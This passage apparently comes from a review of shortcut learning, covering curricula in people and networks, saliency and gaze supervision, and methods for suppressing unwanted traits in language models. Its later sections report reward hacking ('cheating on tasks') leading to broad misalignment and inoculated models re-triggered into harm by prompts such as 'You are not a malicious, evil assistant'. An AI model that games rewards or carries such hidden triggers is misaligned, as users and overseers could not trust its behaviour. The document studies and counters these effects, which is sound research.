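| Both mislead | 3 − 4 − 3.5 = −4.5 | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 |

The background had been compensating for the misleading watermark, so without the background the network gets those pictures wrong. The worst case still improves, from −4.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that in this model it never gets worse as the trainer covers more shortcuts.

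Results on real photographs followed the same pattern. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

The losses can be much larger when many shortcuts remain. In another experiment, Alavi added eight shortcuts to the pictures of cats and dogs and randomised four of them. Average accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures in which only the other four were misleading. A trainer who knew of only the randomised shortcuts would not have had the labels needed to detect this drop.

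## Should training start with easy examples?

A trainer can change the order of the training pictures instead of editing them. A curriculum is a deliberate ordering, usually from easy to hard. Psychologists and animal trainers have started with easy cases for about a century, and experiments on people mostly support this approach. Engineers who tried it with neural networks have often found little benefit.

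### What easy cases do for people

Pavlov rewarded a dog after it saw an ellipse but not after it saw a circle. When the ellipse was almost round, the dog salivated at both. It learned to tell them apart only when Pavlov began with a very long ellipse and gradually made it rounder.

In *Task difficulty and the specificity of perceptual learning* (1997), Merav Ahissar and Shaul Hochstein found something similar in people. People looked at an array of parallel bars and said whether one bar had a different tilt. The array appeared briefly before a second pattern interrupted their view of it. The task was harder when the second pattern came sooner. Learning from easy trials carried over to new tilts and positions, but learning from hard trials mostly did not.

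In *The reverse hierarchy theory of visual perceptual learning*, Ahissar and Hochstein (2004) report that people who saw only hard trials typically learned nothing. A single long look at the display let them start learning from hard trials, which Ahissar and Hochstein called the eureka effect. The hard trials already contained the necessary information, but people couldn't use it until they had seen an easy case. Ahissar and Hochstein think that learning begins in higher visual areas, which respond to objects in many positions, and works back to areas that register finer detail. They concede that this goes beyond the direct evidence about the brain.

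The long look may have shown people which feature to use. *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* (Pashler and Mozer, 2012) tested this idea with students. Some practised only the hard version of a task, while others began with an exaggerated difference that shrank as they improved. Everyone then took a test on the hard version.

| What separated the two categories | Started easy | Hard throughout |
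|---|---|---|
| Length of a tone, with nothing else varying | 67.8% | 66.1% |
| Height of a cartoon demon's horns, with other features varying | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, with a larger difference in height | 97.8% | 67.1% |
| Horn height again, but everyone learned halfway through that it mattered | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| Strength of the demon's colour, with hue and brightness varying | 60.9% | 51.0% |

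Starting with easy examples helped students a great deal when they had to discover the relevant feature, but made no significant difference when they already knew it. A short message on the screen gave them as much benefit as starting easy, much as novice chick sexers gained a lot from a minute of reading.

Pashler and Mozer suggest that exaggerating differences in horn height helps because people estimate the correlation between height and category imprecisely, and larger differences are easier to notice. Exaggeration wouldn't help a learner who estimated the correlation perfectly, because multiplying every difference by five leaves the correlation unchanged. In terms of a one-layer network, exaggeration makes the intended feature more available, and a difference five times as large has 25 times the salience.

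Starting with easy examples may do more than help people notice the right feature. Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning are driven by more than dimensional attention*, told people that they would be sorting sounds by speed. Each person practised on low-pitched and high-pitched sounds, with one range starting easy and the other staying hard. They later did better in the range that had started easy. If the easy examples had only drawn attention to speed, performance should have benefited in both ranges, because speed was the relevant feature in both.

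Starting with easy examples doesn't always help people learn. *Initial Training With Difficult Items Facilitates Information Integration* reports that starting with difficult items was better for categories that required people to combine features, but not for categories that followed a simple rule. Perhaps people could sort the easy items by one feature and so had no reason to combine it with another.

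### Why networks have gained so little

Starting with easy examples requires a score for difficulty and a schedule for adding harder ones. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) scored each picture by how consistently it was classified correctly by networks that had not trained on it. They then tried 180 schedules, each with the pictures in three orders: easy first, hard first and random.

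Wu and colleagues trained over 25,000 networks in all. With standard training on two common sets of small photographs, none of the 540 combinations they tried gave a statistically significant improvement. Starting with easy pictures did help when they cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352, or when some of the labels were wrong.

One possible reason is that networks already learn easy examples first without a curriculum. Wu and colleagues found that similar networks learned pictures in much the same order even when the pictures were shown in random order. With enough time, a network can learn the hard pictures after the easy ones. People in experiments rarely get that much time, so it may be fairest to compare them with networks that train briefly.

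Another obstacle, which *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) points out, is that most datasets don't record how difficult each example is. Engineers therefore often have to use a network to estimate difficulty, and the pictures it scores as easy may differ from the ones a human teacher would choose.

### A rule with two exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people and networks the same short training in sorting cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs had two versions each of wings, antennae and body pattern, making eight different bugs. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them but not for the other two, which were exceptions.

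If each feature x is +1 or −1, the answer y can be written as

y = ½(x₂ − x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)

where x₂ is the feature in the simple rule. It is the only feature that predicts anything by itself. The other two matter only in combination, as in the XOR task, so a learner who examines features one at a time has no reason to keep them.

The experiment had 207 participants, who each saw 240 bugs, including 60 exceptions, in five blocks and were told the right answer after every choice. In the simple-to-complex order, exceptions rose steadily from none in the first block to half of the last. The complex-to-simple order reversed this, and a third group saw one exception in every four bugs throughout.

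For each person, the researchers trained a network with 32 hidden units on the same sequence of bugs that person saw. They chose the learning rate and the amount of internal noise so that the networks' learning curves matched people's. They then worked out which strategy best described each learner's answers in a final test without feedback.

| Strategy in the final test | Simple to complex | Constant mix | Complex to simple |
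|---|---|---|---|
| People using the rule and exceptions | 65.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| Networks using the rule and exceptions | 51.4% | 41.3% | 29.2% |
| People using only the rule | 22.2% | 30.2% | 56.9% |
| Networks using only the rule | 19.4% | 39.7% | 58.3% |

People showed a simplicity bias like the one found in networks. With the constant mix, many were already applying the simple rule in the first block, so accuracy on the exceptions was only 44%, which is worse than guessing. By the third block, 47.6% were following the rule alone and 25.4% had the full solution. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell below chance before recovering.

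The orders produced different results partly because of what the learners saw last. One group had just finished a block in which half the bugs were exceptions, while another had just finished a block with none. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network an extra block with the same mix, the disadvantage of the complex-to-simple order disappeared, and the advantage of the simple-to-complex order on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. People didn't get an extra block, so forgetting may partly explain their low score of 19.4%.

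The simple-to-complex order also concentrated the exceptions toward the end. The simple rule was right for every bug in the first block but only half of those in the last, no better than guessing. The last block therefore had as many counterexamples as ordinary examples, which resembles group balancing. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of learning the rule first from the benefit of seeing many exceptions close together.

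### Recovering a discarded feature

Rubruck and colleagues explain the benefit by how the network's hidden units respond. Early in training, these units respond almost entirely to the feature in the simple rule, and differences in the other features barely affect the network's activity. The researchers call this compression. It is hard to reverse because paths with tiny weights also learn slowly, as in the two-layer network described earlier. But a run of exceptions produces large errors, which can revive the discarded features.

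To measure compression, they used the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Each λ_i is the amount of variation in the hidden units' activity along one direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 2 if it is spread equally over two. At the end of training, the ratio averaged 2.37 with the simple-to-complex order and 2.27 with the constant mix. The difference is small, but networks with higher ratios tended to do better on the exceptions (r = .70).

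If the curriculum works by reversing compression, it should help most when earlier experience has caused a lot of compression. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned to sort different bugs. Half used a rule based on one feature, and the others used an XOR rule, which forced them to keep two features in mind. Everyone then learned the rule with exceptions, either in the simple-to-complex order or with the constant mix.

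| Earlier training | Full solution in last block, constant mix | Full solution in last block, simple to complex |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 41.7% | 78.8% |
| XOR | 51.4% | 73.4% |

The curriculum helped both groups, but it helped more after training on one feature, as predicted. Matched networks showed the same pattern. After training on one feature, their participation ratio was 1.09, and the curriculum later improved their accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points. After training on XOR, the ratio was 2.93 and the improvement was 1.8 points.

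The researchers measured how much people slowed down when a feature changed from one bug to the next, which suggests that they were attending to it. They did not measure compression in people's brains. By this measure, people who had concentrated more on the single relevant feature in the earlier task benefited more from the curriculum later.

The researchers also repeated the simulation with the hidden layer frozen, so that only the output weights could change. Earlier training then made no difference to the size of the benefit, which supports the idea that compression caused the difference in the original simulation. But the frozen networks still gained about 11 points from the curriculum, more than the ordinary networks did, although the comparison isn't exact because the frozen networks started with larger weights. A learner that can only reweight fixed features can therefore also benefit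 from the curriculum, so reversing compression can't be the whole explanation.

### An order that traps the learner

Starting with cases that are easy for the wrong reason can do lasting damage. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people a cloud of moving dots, most of them yellow or blue. The correct key depended on colour and direction together. For instance, yellow dots moving up and blue dots moving down needed one key, while yellow dots moving down and blue dots moving up needed the other.

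The researchers compared four ways of arranging 100 practice trials. The ascending group started with trials in which the dots' direction was obvious, and the direction became harder to see as practice went on. A second group saw only hard trials, and a third saw the ascending group's difficulty levels in random order.

The fourth order, which the researchers designed to be bad, began mostly with two of the four combinations and ended mostly with the other two. If the dots are all yellow, direction alone gives the answer. When the dots are later all blue, direction alone is again enough, but the keys are swapped. A learner can do well early and late in training without combining colour and direction.

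For each order, Strittmatter and colleagues first simulated 10,000 networks with four hidden units on an equivalent task. They counted a learner as successful if it got more than 65% right on a final test of hard trials with all four combinations.

| Order | Networks successful at end of training | Networks successful in test | People successful at end of training | People successful in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
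| Ascending | 11.62% | 11.46% | 72% | 60% |
| Hard throughout | 0% | 0% | 24% | 30% |
| Random | 18.96% | 1.07% | 46% | 40% |
| Bad | 99.97% | 0% | 63% | 16% |

Almost every network trained in the bad order looked successful at the end of training, but none passed the test. The researchers then trained the networks on hard trials for up to 1,000 times as long as the original training. Networks first trained in the hard or random order eventually caught up with those trained in the ascending order. Networks first trained in the bad order never rose above chance, even though the new trials contained all the counterexamples they needed.

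People also did worst after the bad order. The test had only 16 trials, so about 10% of people would pass by guessing, barely fewer than the 16% who passed. The study didn't test whether people would recover with more practice.

Presenting one cue at a time isn't always harmful. Mi and Summerfield found in *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* that it helped people who later had to combine several cues. In their probabilistic task, each cue can be informative on its own. In the dot task, however, direction is uninformative without colour, so whatever people learn about direction alone is wrong half the time.

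### When easy examples are suspicious

In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) recommend almost the opposite of starting with easy examples. They argue that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so if a very simple network can classify a picture of a horse, it may be using the green background. They therefore give less weight to any example that a weak network solves confidently when they train a stronger one.

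They first train the weak network on the whole dataset. If it gives the right answer for picture i a probability of p_i, the stronger network's loss on that picture gets the weight

w_i = 1 − p_i

The training program then divides the weights in each batch by their sum. Suppose 30 pictures in a batch of 100 contain a shortcut, and the weak network gives each of them a probability of 0.98 and each of the other 70 a probability of 0.6. The weights are 0.02 and 0.4, so the shortcut pictures' share of the total weight drops from 30% to about 2%.

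Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of categories from a set of small photographs. They added a feature that indicated the category to 30% of the training pictures. The feature was either a faint pattern of noise or a short red or blue line in the corner. Ordinary networks did very well when the feature indicated the right category and badly when it indicated the wrong one. With the new weights, the networks did about equally well whether the feature was right, wrong or missing.

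The network that supplies the weights has to be weak. When a full-sized network supplied them, it gave low weights to ordinary pictures too, and the method worked much less well. A simple classifier that used the weak network's weights to detect the added line was right 91.5% of the time. With the full-sized network's weights, it was right 70% of the time, which is what it would have scored by labeling every picture "no line".

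Choosing a suitable weak network takes judgement. Dagaev and colleagues also propose treating it as a warning sign of a shortcut when a simple network does nearly as well as a deep one. On handwritten digits with a different colour for each number, a simple network scored 97.0% and a deep one 99.9%. But on ordinary digits they scored 90.8% and 99.6%, so a high score from a simple network may only mean that the task is easy.

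The method also needs some pictures without the shortcut. If every picture had a coloured line, the weak network might solve them all equally well. The weights would then all be equal, and once they were divided by their sum, the method would be the same as ordinary training.

### Easy because of which feature?

The advice to start with easy examples and the advice to distrust them conflict only if all easy examples are easy for the same reason. A photograph of a cow may be easy to classify because the cow is large and seen from the side, or because it is standing on grass. Starting with large, side-on cows makes the intended feature easier to learn, whereas starting with cows on grass makes the network more likely to learn the grass first.

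The one-layer network with two cues that always agree shows how much this can matter. Suppose the background is four times as salient as the animal's shape. The table gives each cue's final share of the output when different first stages are followed by ordinary training until no error is left.

| First stage | Shape | Background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| Shape exaggerated threefold, background still present | 32% | 68% |
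| Shape alone, until its strength is 0.9 | 92% | 8% |
| Background alone, until its strength is 0.9 | 2% | 98% |

The last row is Kamin's blocking experiment. Pashler and Mozer describe a teaching method with the same structure, in which a teacher prints two unfamiliar letters in red and green and then gradually removes the colours. A careful study of pigeons found that this kind of help was less effective than trial and error, but that exaggerating the relevant difference worked well.

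Exaggeration helps much less in the case in the second row of the table than it did for the students sorting demons. The demons' irrelevant features varied at random, so the students couldn't use them as a shortcut in place of horn height. When a shortcut predicts the answer as well as the intended feature does, removing the shortcut from the early examples helps more. For cows, that could mean starting with animals on a plain background.

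The same distinction fits both 2026 experiments. The simple rule for sorting bugs was part of the full solution and remained correct for six of the eight bugs. In the bad order for the dots, what the learner picked up first was wrong for most later practice trials. The ascending order made direction easy to see but still required people to combine it with colour.

It also suggests that using a network to choose the easy examples is risky. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network would presumably classify birds on their usual backgrounds most easily. A curriculum based on its scores would then start with the pictures that Dagaev and colleagues' method is meant to give less weight to. A conflict test could show why a picture is easy, but only if someone already suspects the background.

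### Evidence from larger models

Experiments on the order of training data for language models have had mixed results. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared several orders for the same mathematical questions and answers. Following the textbook's chapter order and starting with questions about steps missing from proofs beat a shuffled order in all 18 comparisons. The average advantage grew from 4.3 to 7.7 points as training data increased. But later chapters of a textbook often build on earlier ones, so this order provides more than a gradual rise in difficulty.

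*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) also found that models did better with ordered text than with the same text shuffled. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained a language model to design neural networks. Random order reached about the same best score at most stages but gave less stable results.

The effects can also differ from one skill to another. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Ordering the training examples one way improved accuracy on a type of question grammar by about 9 points on average, but not in the largest model. Ordering them by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

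These comparisons measured how well the models performed, not which of two features they relied on when both fitted the training data, so they don't show that starting with easy examples can make a large model stop relying on a shortcut, or that a bad order can keep it relying on one. The too-good-to-be-true approach has slightly broader support, since Sanh and colleagues had already used a similar method on language tasks in 2020.

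The results for small networks may not carry over to larger ones. Strittmatter and colleagues based their simulations on earlier work by Sarao Mannelli and others, in which ordering examples from easy to hard helped small networks but did not significantly improve a deep one. A large network has many more hidden units, so some may still respond to a feature that the others have discarded.

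## Can a neural network be told where to look?

A curriculum changes the order of the examples but leaves the learner to find the right feature. A human teacher can also point the feature out, as Biederman and Shiffrar did when they taught novices to sex chicks by telling them where to find the bead and which shapes meant male. An image classifier can't take verbal instructions, so its trainer has to express the advice numerically, for example by adding a penalty to the loss or hiding part of the picture.

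This kind of help would be most valuable when the training pictures contain no counterexamples. Without them, Group DRO and last-layer retraining both did badly on Waterbirds.

### Penalising the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had a person mark the parts of each training picture that should not matter. They then trained the network to minimise

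L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where y_nk is 1 if picture n belongs to category k and ŷ_nk is the probability the network assigns to that category. In the second term, x_nd is the value of pixel d, and A_nd is 1 if the person marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. This term grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the network's output. The third term keeps the weights θ small.

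A one-layer network shows why this could work without counterexamples. Suppose its shape cue and background cue always agree, with weights w_s and w_b. The output changes by w_b for each unit of change in the background, so a penalty of this kind makes the loss

(1 − w_s − w_b)² + λw_b²

The penalty reduces the solutions with zero loss from any shape and background weights that add up to 1 to just one, with a shape weight of 1 and a background weight of 0. A pair of edited pictures had the same effect in the earlier example, but the trainer had to supply a picture of a bird on the wrong background.

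Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained on digits without squares.

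They also made tiny pictures that a network could classify by two equally good rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule, which was easier to learn. Penalising the network for using the corners was enough to make it learn the top-row rule, whereas Malhotra and colleagues' participants often failed even after the researchers told them which kind of feature to look for. The switch took about 1,000 marked pictures, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

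The trainer also has to decide how strong the penalty should be. Accuracy on pictures set aside from the training data is a poor guide, because those pictures contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend making the penalty about as large as the ordinary loss.

If nobody knows what to mark, the method can search for networks that rely on different pixels. The researchers trained a network, found the pixels that most affected its output, penalised reliance on them, and trained again. On the digits, one round was enough to recover normal accuracy, but after several more the network sometimes went back to using the squares. A person still has to examine the resulting networks and choose one.

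These networks were small, the pictures were simple, and each shortcut had a known position. The hospital an X-ray came from is a harder shortcut to deal with. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of the image, including those a radiologist would want the network to use.

### Radiologists' eye movements

Marking thousands of X-rays by hand is expensive, but an eye tracker can record where radiologists look while they work. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from five radiologists and three trainees, who each graded the severity of COVID-19 in the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. For each reading, the researchers blacked out the areas the reader had not looked at. They trained seven kinds of network on these masked images, then trained new final layers on the complete X-rays.

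They tested the networks on 2,897 X-rays of other patients from the same hospital group, and on two outside collections without further training. The table shows the change in percentage points from a baseline without gaze. The F1 score combines the share of cases of each grade that a network finds with how often it is right when it assigns that grade.

| Whose gaze | F1, same hospital group | AUC, first outside collection | AUC, second outside collection |
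|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three trainees | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| All eight | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Combining several people's gaze clearly helped at the original hospitals and on the first outside collection, where the AUC rose from 68.8% to 73.0% with all eight readers. On the second outside collection, no group's combined gaze made a statistically significant difference, while a single reader's gaze lowered performance on average by a statistically significant amount. The vision transformer got worse on all seven main measures at the original hospitals.

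The gaze may not have caused the gains. The researchers trained every weight in the gaze networks but only the final layers of the baseline. That difference probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because they also trained every weight in the one-reader networks, which did no better than the baseline on outside X-rays. But the eight-reader networks had about eight times as many masked images to learn from as the one-reader networks. The number of images can't fully explain the gains either, because the five radiologists supplied 68% more than the three trainees and their images produced no larger gain. Masks placed at random would make a better control.

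Radiologists' gaze also varies a good deal. A typical mask from one reader kept about a fifth of the image, and two readers' masks shared only 41% of the area they covered between them. The reader whose gaze helped most at the original hospitals came last of the eight on both outside collections. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists read 41 chest X-rays, and their gaze paths correlated only moderately (.55 horizontally and .58 vertically).

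Gaze can also be added to the loss. *Eyes on the Image* (2025) describes a network that has to match its attention map to a smoothed map of where radiologists looked. Either way, the network receives the positions but not the reasons for looking there, and a radiologist may look at a shadow for a long time in order to dismiss it.

### Maps of what people find important

Researchers can ask people which parts of a picture matter instead of tracking their eyes. In an online game called ClickMe, a person uncovered parts of an ImageNet photograph until a neural network could recognise the object. The game produced maps of how often people chose each part of 196,499 pictures.

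Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with saliency maps from 84 networks. A score of 100% meant that a network's maps matched people's maps as closely as people's maps matched each other. The best network scored 38%. Among the more accurate networks of the time, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. Half of the 84 networks scored no higher than a single average map, which favoured the middle of every picture.

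The researchers then trained four networks with a loss that included the difference between the two maps:

L = λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖ + ordinary loss + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's saliency map and φ is the human map. P_i blurs and shrinks a map to scale i, z makes the two maps' values comparable, and the plus sign keeps only the areas of above-average importance. Unlike the penalty on marked pixels, this loss also encourages the network to use particular areas.

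A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. The accuracy gain is encouraging, but it was measured on ordinary photographs, where many shortcuts still work, so it doesn't show that the network would do better under different conditions.

Fel and colleagues tested whether the network used the important areas as people do. They showed 199 people pictures in which only some of the most important pixels were visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The transformer trained on human maps needed about as much of the picture as people did to reach a given level of performance, while the ordinary transformer needed more. The loss didn't require this, so the training had changed more than how the saliency map looked.

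### Which one is the odd one out?

A map can show that the animal matters more than the grass, but not that a lizard is more like a dog than like a leaf. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to teach networks this kind of similarity. They started with existing human judgements about 1,854 objects, in which people saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out.

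A network describes each picture by a list of numbers, x. The similarity S_ij of two pictures is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For three pictures i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the closest pair is then

e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk))

Suppose a network gives a green lizard and a leaf a similarity of 2, the lizard and a dog 1, and the dog and the leaf 0. It will pick the dog as the odd one out with 67% probability, but most people would presumably pick the leaf. Training should raise the similarity between the two animals and lower the similarity between the two green things.

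There were too few human judgements to retrain a large network directly, so the researchers started with SigLIP, a model trained on images and text. They learned a linear transformation of its image representations, x′ = Wx + b, that made its choices more like people's. Agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people set an upper limit of 66.7%. The researchers then used the adjusted model to label about ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures and trained other networks to match its probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

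To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from quite different categories, a standard vision transformer's agreement with the majority rose from 36.1% to 67.7% after this training. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. The transformer had originally placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but the training moved them closer to other animals.

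The networks also did better on several tests with changed conditions. All of them improved when tested on subtypes that weren't in the training set, such as new breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on average. Learning a category from a single labelled picture improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. But SigLIP models got slightly worse at recognising corrupted photographs and artistic versions of objects, and the newer SigLIP2 gained little or nothing on the ImageNet tests with changed conditions.

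As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure without first adjusting the teacher to match human judgements. Most of the improvement in learning from one picture remained, so it came from copying a strong model. The human judgements added a small but consistent benefit.

Similarity judgements don't target a particular shortcut, which is useful when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Unlike Waterbirds, the tests did not make a shortcut conflict with the intended feature, so it is unclear how much this training would help a network that relied on a shortcut.

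### Removing a direction inside a language model

A language model can learn an unwanted trait, such as the general harmfulness that came from training on insecure code. A trainer can't mark such a trait at any position in the text, but it may correspond to a direction in the model's internal activity.

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to make use of this. Suppose h is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model, and v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the unwanted concept. During training, the method replaces h with

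h′ = h − (h · v)v

If v points along the first of two coordinates, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The method can remove several directions at once. It also removes them from the error signal that travels back through the model to adjust the weights, so training can't reduce errors by relying more on those directions. The method resembles the penalty on marked pixels, except that someone has to find the direction first.

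Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared an adapted version of concept ablation with several other methods, including their own. They used nine training datasets, each of which taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one, the answers gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim was a model that spoke French without becoming harmful. On average, other methods better balanced keeping the wanted trait with suppressing the unwanted one. This is only moderate evidence against concept ablation, because the results varied greatly between datasets and the researchers were testing a rival method. One possible weakness of concept ablation is that the model could represent the same trait along directions the trainer hasn't found.

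### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting looks like the opposite approach. In the training examples, the trainer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this with two traits that always occurred together. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits and carried them over to other questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, often in capitals, once that prompt was removed. With a prompt about capital letters instead, it learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

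The answers alone gave no sign of which habit to keep. The prompt supplied this information without any new examples.

The method also worked on broader traits. Tan and colleagues tested it on three datasets that made models generally harmful, including the insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the general harm for all three, and the models still learned the narrow task. For the insecure code, a more specific prompt telling the model that its code often had a subtle error also worked. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not work, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

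Wichers and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model kept nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. They also found that if a prompt is too strong, training can push the model away from the trait the prompt asks for. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used the method in production reinforcement learning. According to Riché and colleagues, it led to a 75–90% reduction in the broad misalignment that resulted from cheating on tasks.

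However, the prompt works only if it can bring out the trait before training starts. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a cipher, hoping that it would learn French without the cipher. The model couldn't write the cipher on request, so the prompt didn't stop it from learning to. The prompt also failed when the unwanted trait was hate speech, because the model refused to produce any. In reinforcement learning, asking for bad behaviour can make the model try more of it during training. Inoculating against one trait can also weaken another. For example, the prompt about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capital letters less well.

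A more worrying failure is that inoculation may only hide the trait. Models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" could become harmful again when prompted with "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". Prompts with a similar structure or some of the same words could also have this effect, even if they asked for nothing harmful. Apparently the models had learned to show the trait when given certain kinds of prompt.

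Riché and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, froze it, kept it attached during the rest of training, and then removed it. In three tests, the simplest version added none of these hidden triggers, and it also worked on the cipher and the hate speech. But it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting, and versions that kept more of the wanted trait also left more triggers.

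### Is this blocking?

Kamin's rats learned little about a light when a noise already predicted the shock. Inoculation may work for a similar reason. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose the training examples show a trait at strength 1, and the prompt already produces it at 0.8. The remaining error is 0.2, so if the prompt's contribution stays fixed, the model's general tendency can grow by only 0.2, which is all that remains when the trainer removes the prompt.

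Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment structured much like Kamin's. They first taught a model to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. When the Bob prompt was present during this training, little of the Spanish carried over to a neutral prompt. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect on capitals.

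Neither Tan and colleagues nor Riché and colleagues mention blocking when they explain their methods, so the connection is an analogy. It fits the adapter better than the prompt, because the adapter's weights are frozen, whereas training can change how a model responds to a prompt. Blocking is also unreliable in animals, so the animal experiments are no reason to expect inoculation to work, and the evidence for that has to come from experiments on models.

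### The right place for the wrong reason

The main objection to telling a network where to look is that its explanation may improve while its decisions still depend on the shortcut. For example, a penalty on pixels measures only how the output responds to small changes in them. Suppose the background input x is always +1 or −1, and one unit in the network computes tanh(5x), an S-shaped function. When x changes from −1 to +1, the unit's value goes from almost −1 to almost +1, but its slope at either end is only 0.0009. The penalty would be tiny even if the network's answer depended entirely on the background.

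Explanations can also miss a shortcut that the network is using. Ross and colleagues combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, so that a network could use either to sort the examples. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test, so the network was relying on them. But LIME, a popular program that explains a decision by varying the inputs, picked out only a tumour measurement. The slopes used in the penalty did reveal the reliance on flower measurements in this case.

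Even a correct map gives only a location. A network that uses the lungs in an X-ray might be detecting pneumonia, or it might be detecting the image quality of a particular hospital's scanner. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the suspected feature or the setting and see what happens to the answers:

| Test | Result if the network relies on the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Swap the suspected feature between positive and negative images | The answers follow the feature, and swapping other patches of the same size has less effect |
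| Hide the intended feature and leave the rest | The network still predicts the label well |
| Use new data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label | Accuracy falls towards chance |

The network trained on handwritten digits with grey squares passed a test of the third kind, in which the squares' shade was random. The gaze-trained networks were tested at a new hospital, which is a weaker version of this test because the new hospital may share some of the old one's shortcuts. Comparing patients within one hospital would be more informative for a feature such as scanner quality, which researchers can't easily cut out and swap.

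Testing a language model without its training prompt can be as misleading as a good-looking saliency map. A better test also tries prompts that resemble the training prompt, including its negation. Riché and colleagues also used an automated auditor, which held 20 conversations with each of several models to find prompts that produced harmful answers. They then tried the most effective prompts on all the models. The models trained with the simplest adapter gave no more harmful answers than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence because the auditor could have missed a trigger.
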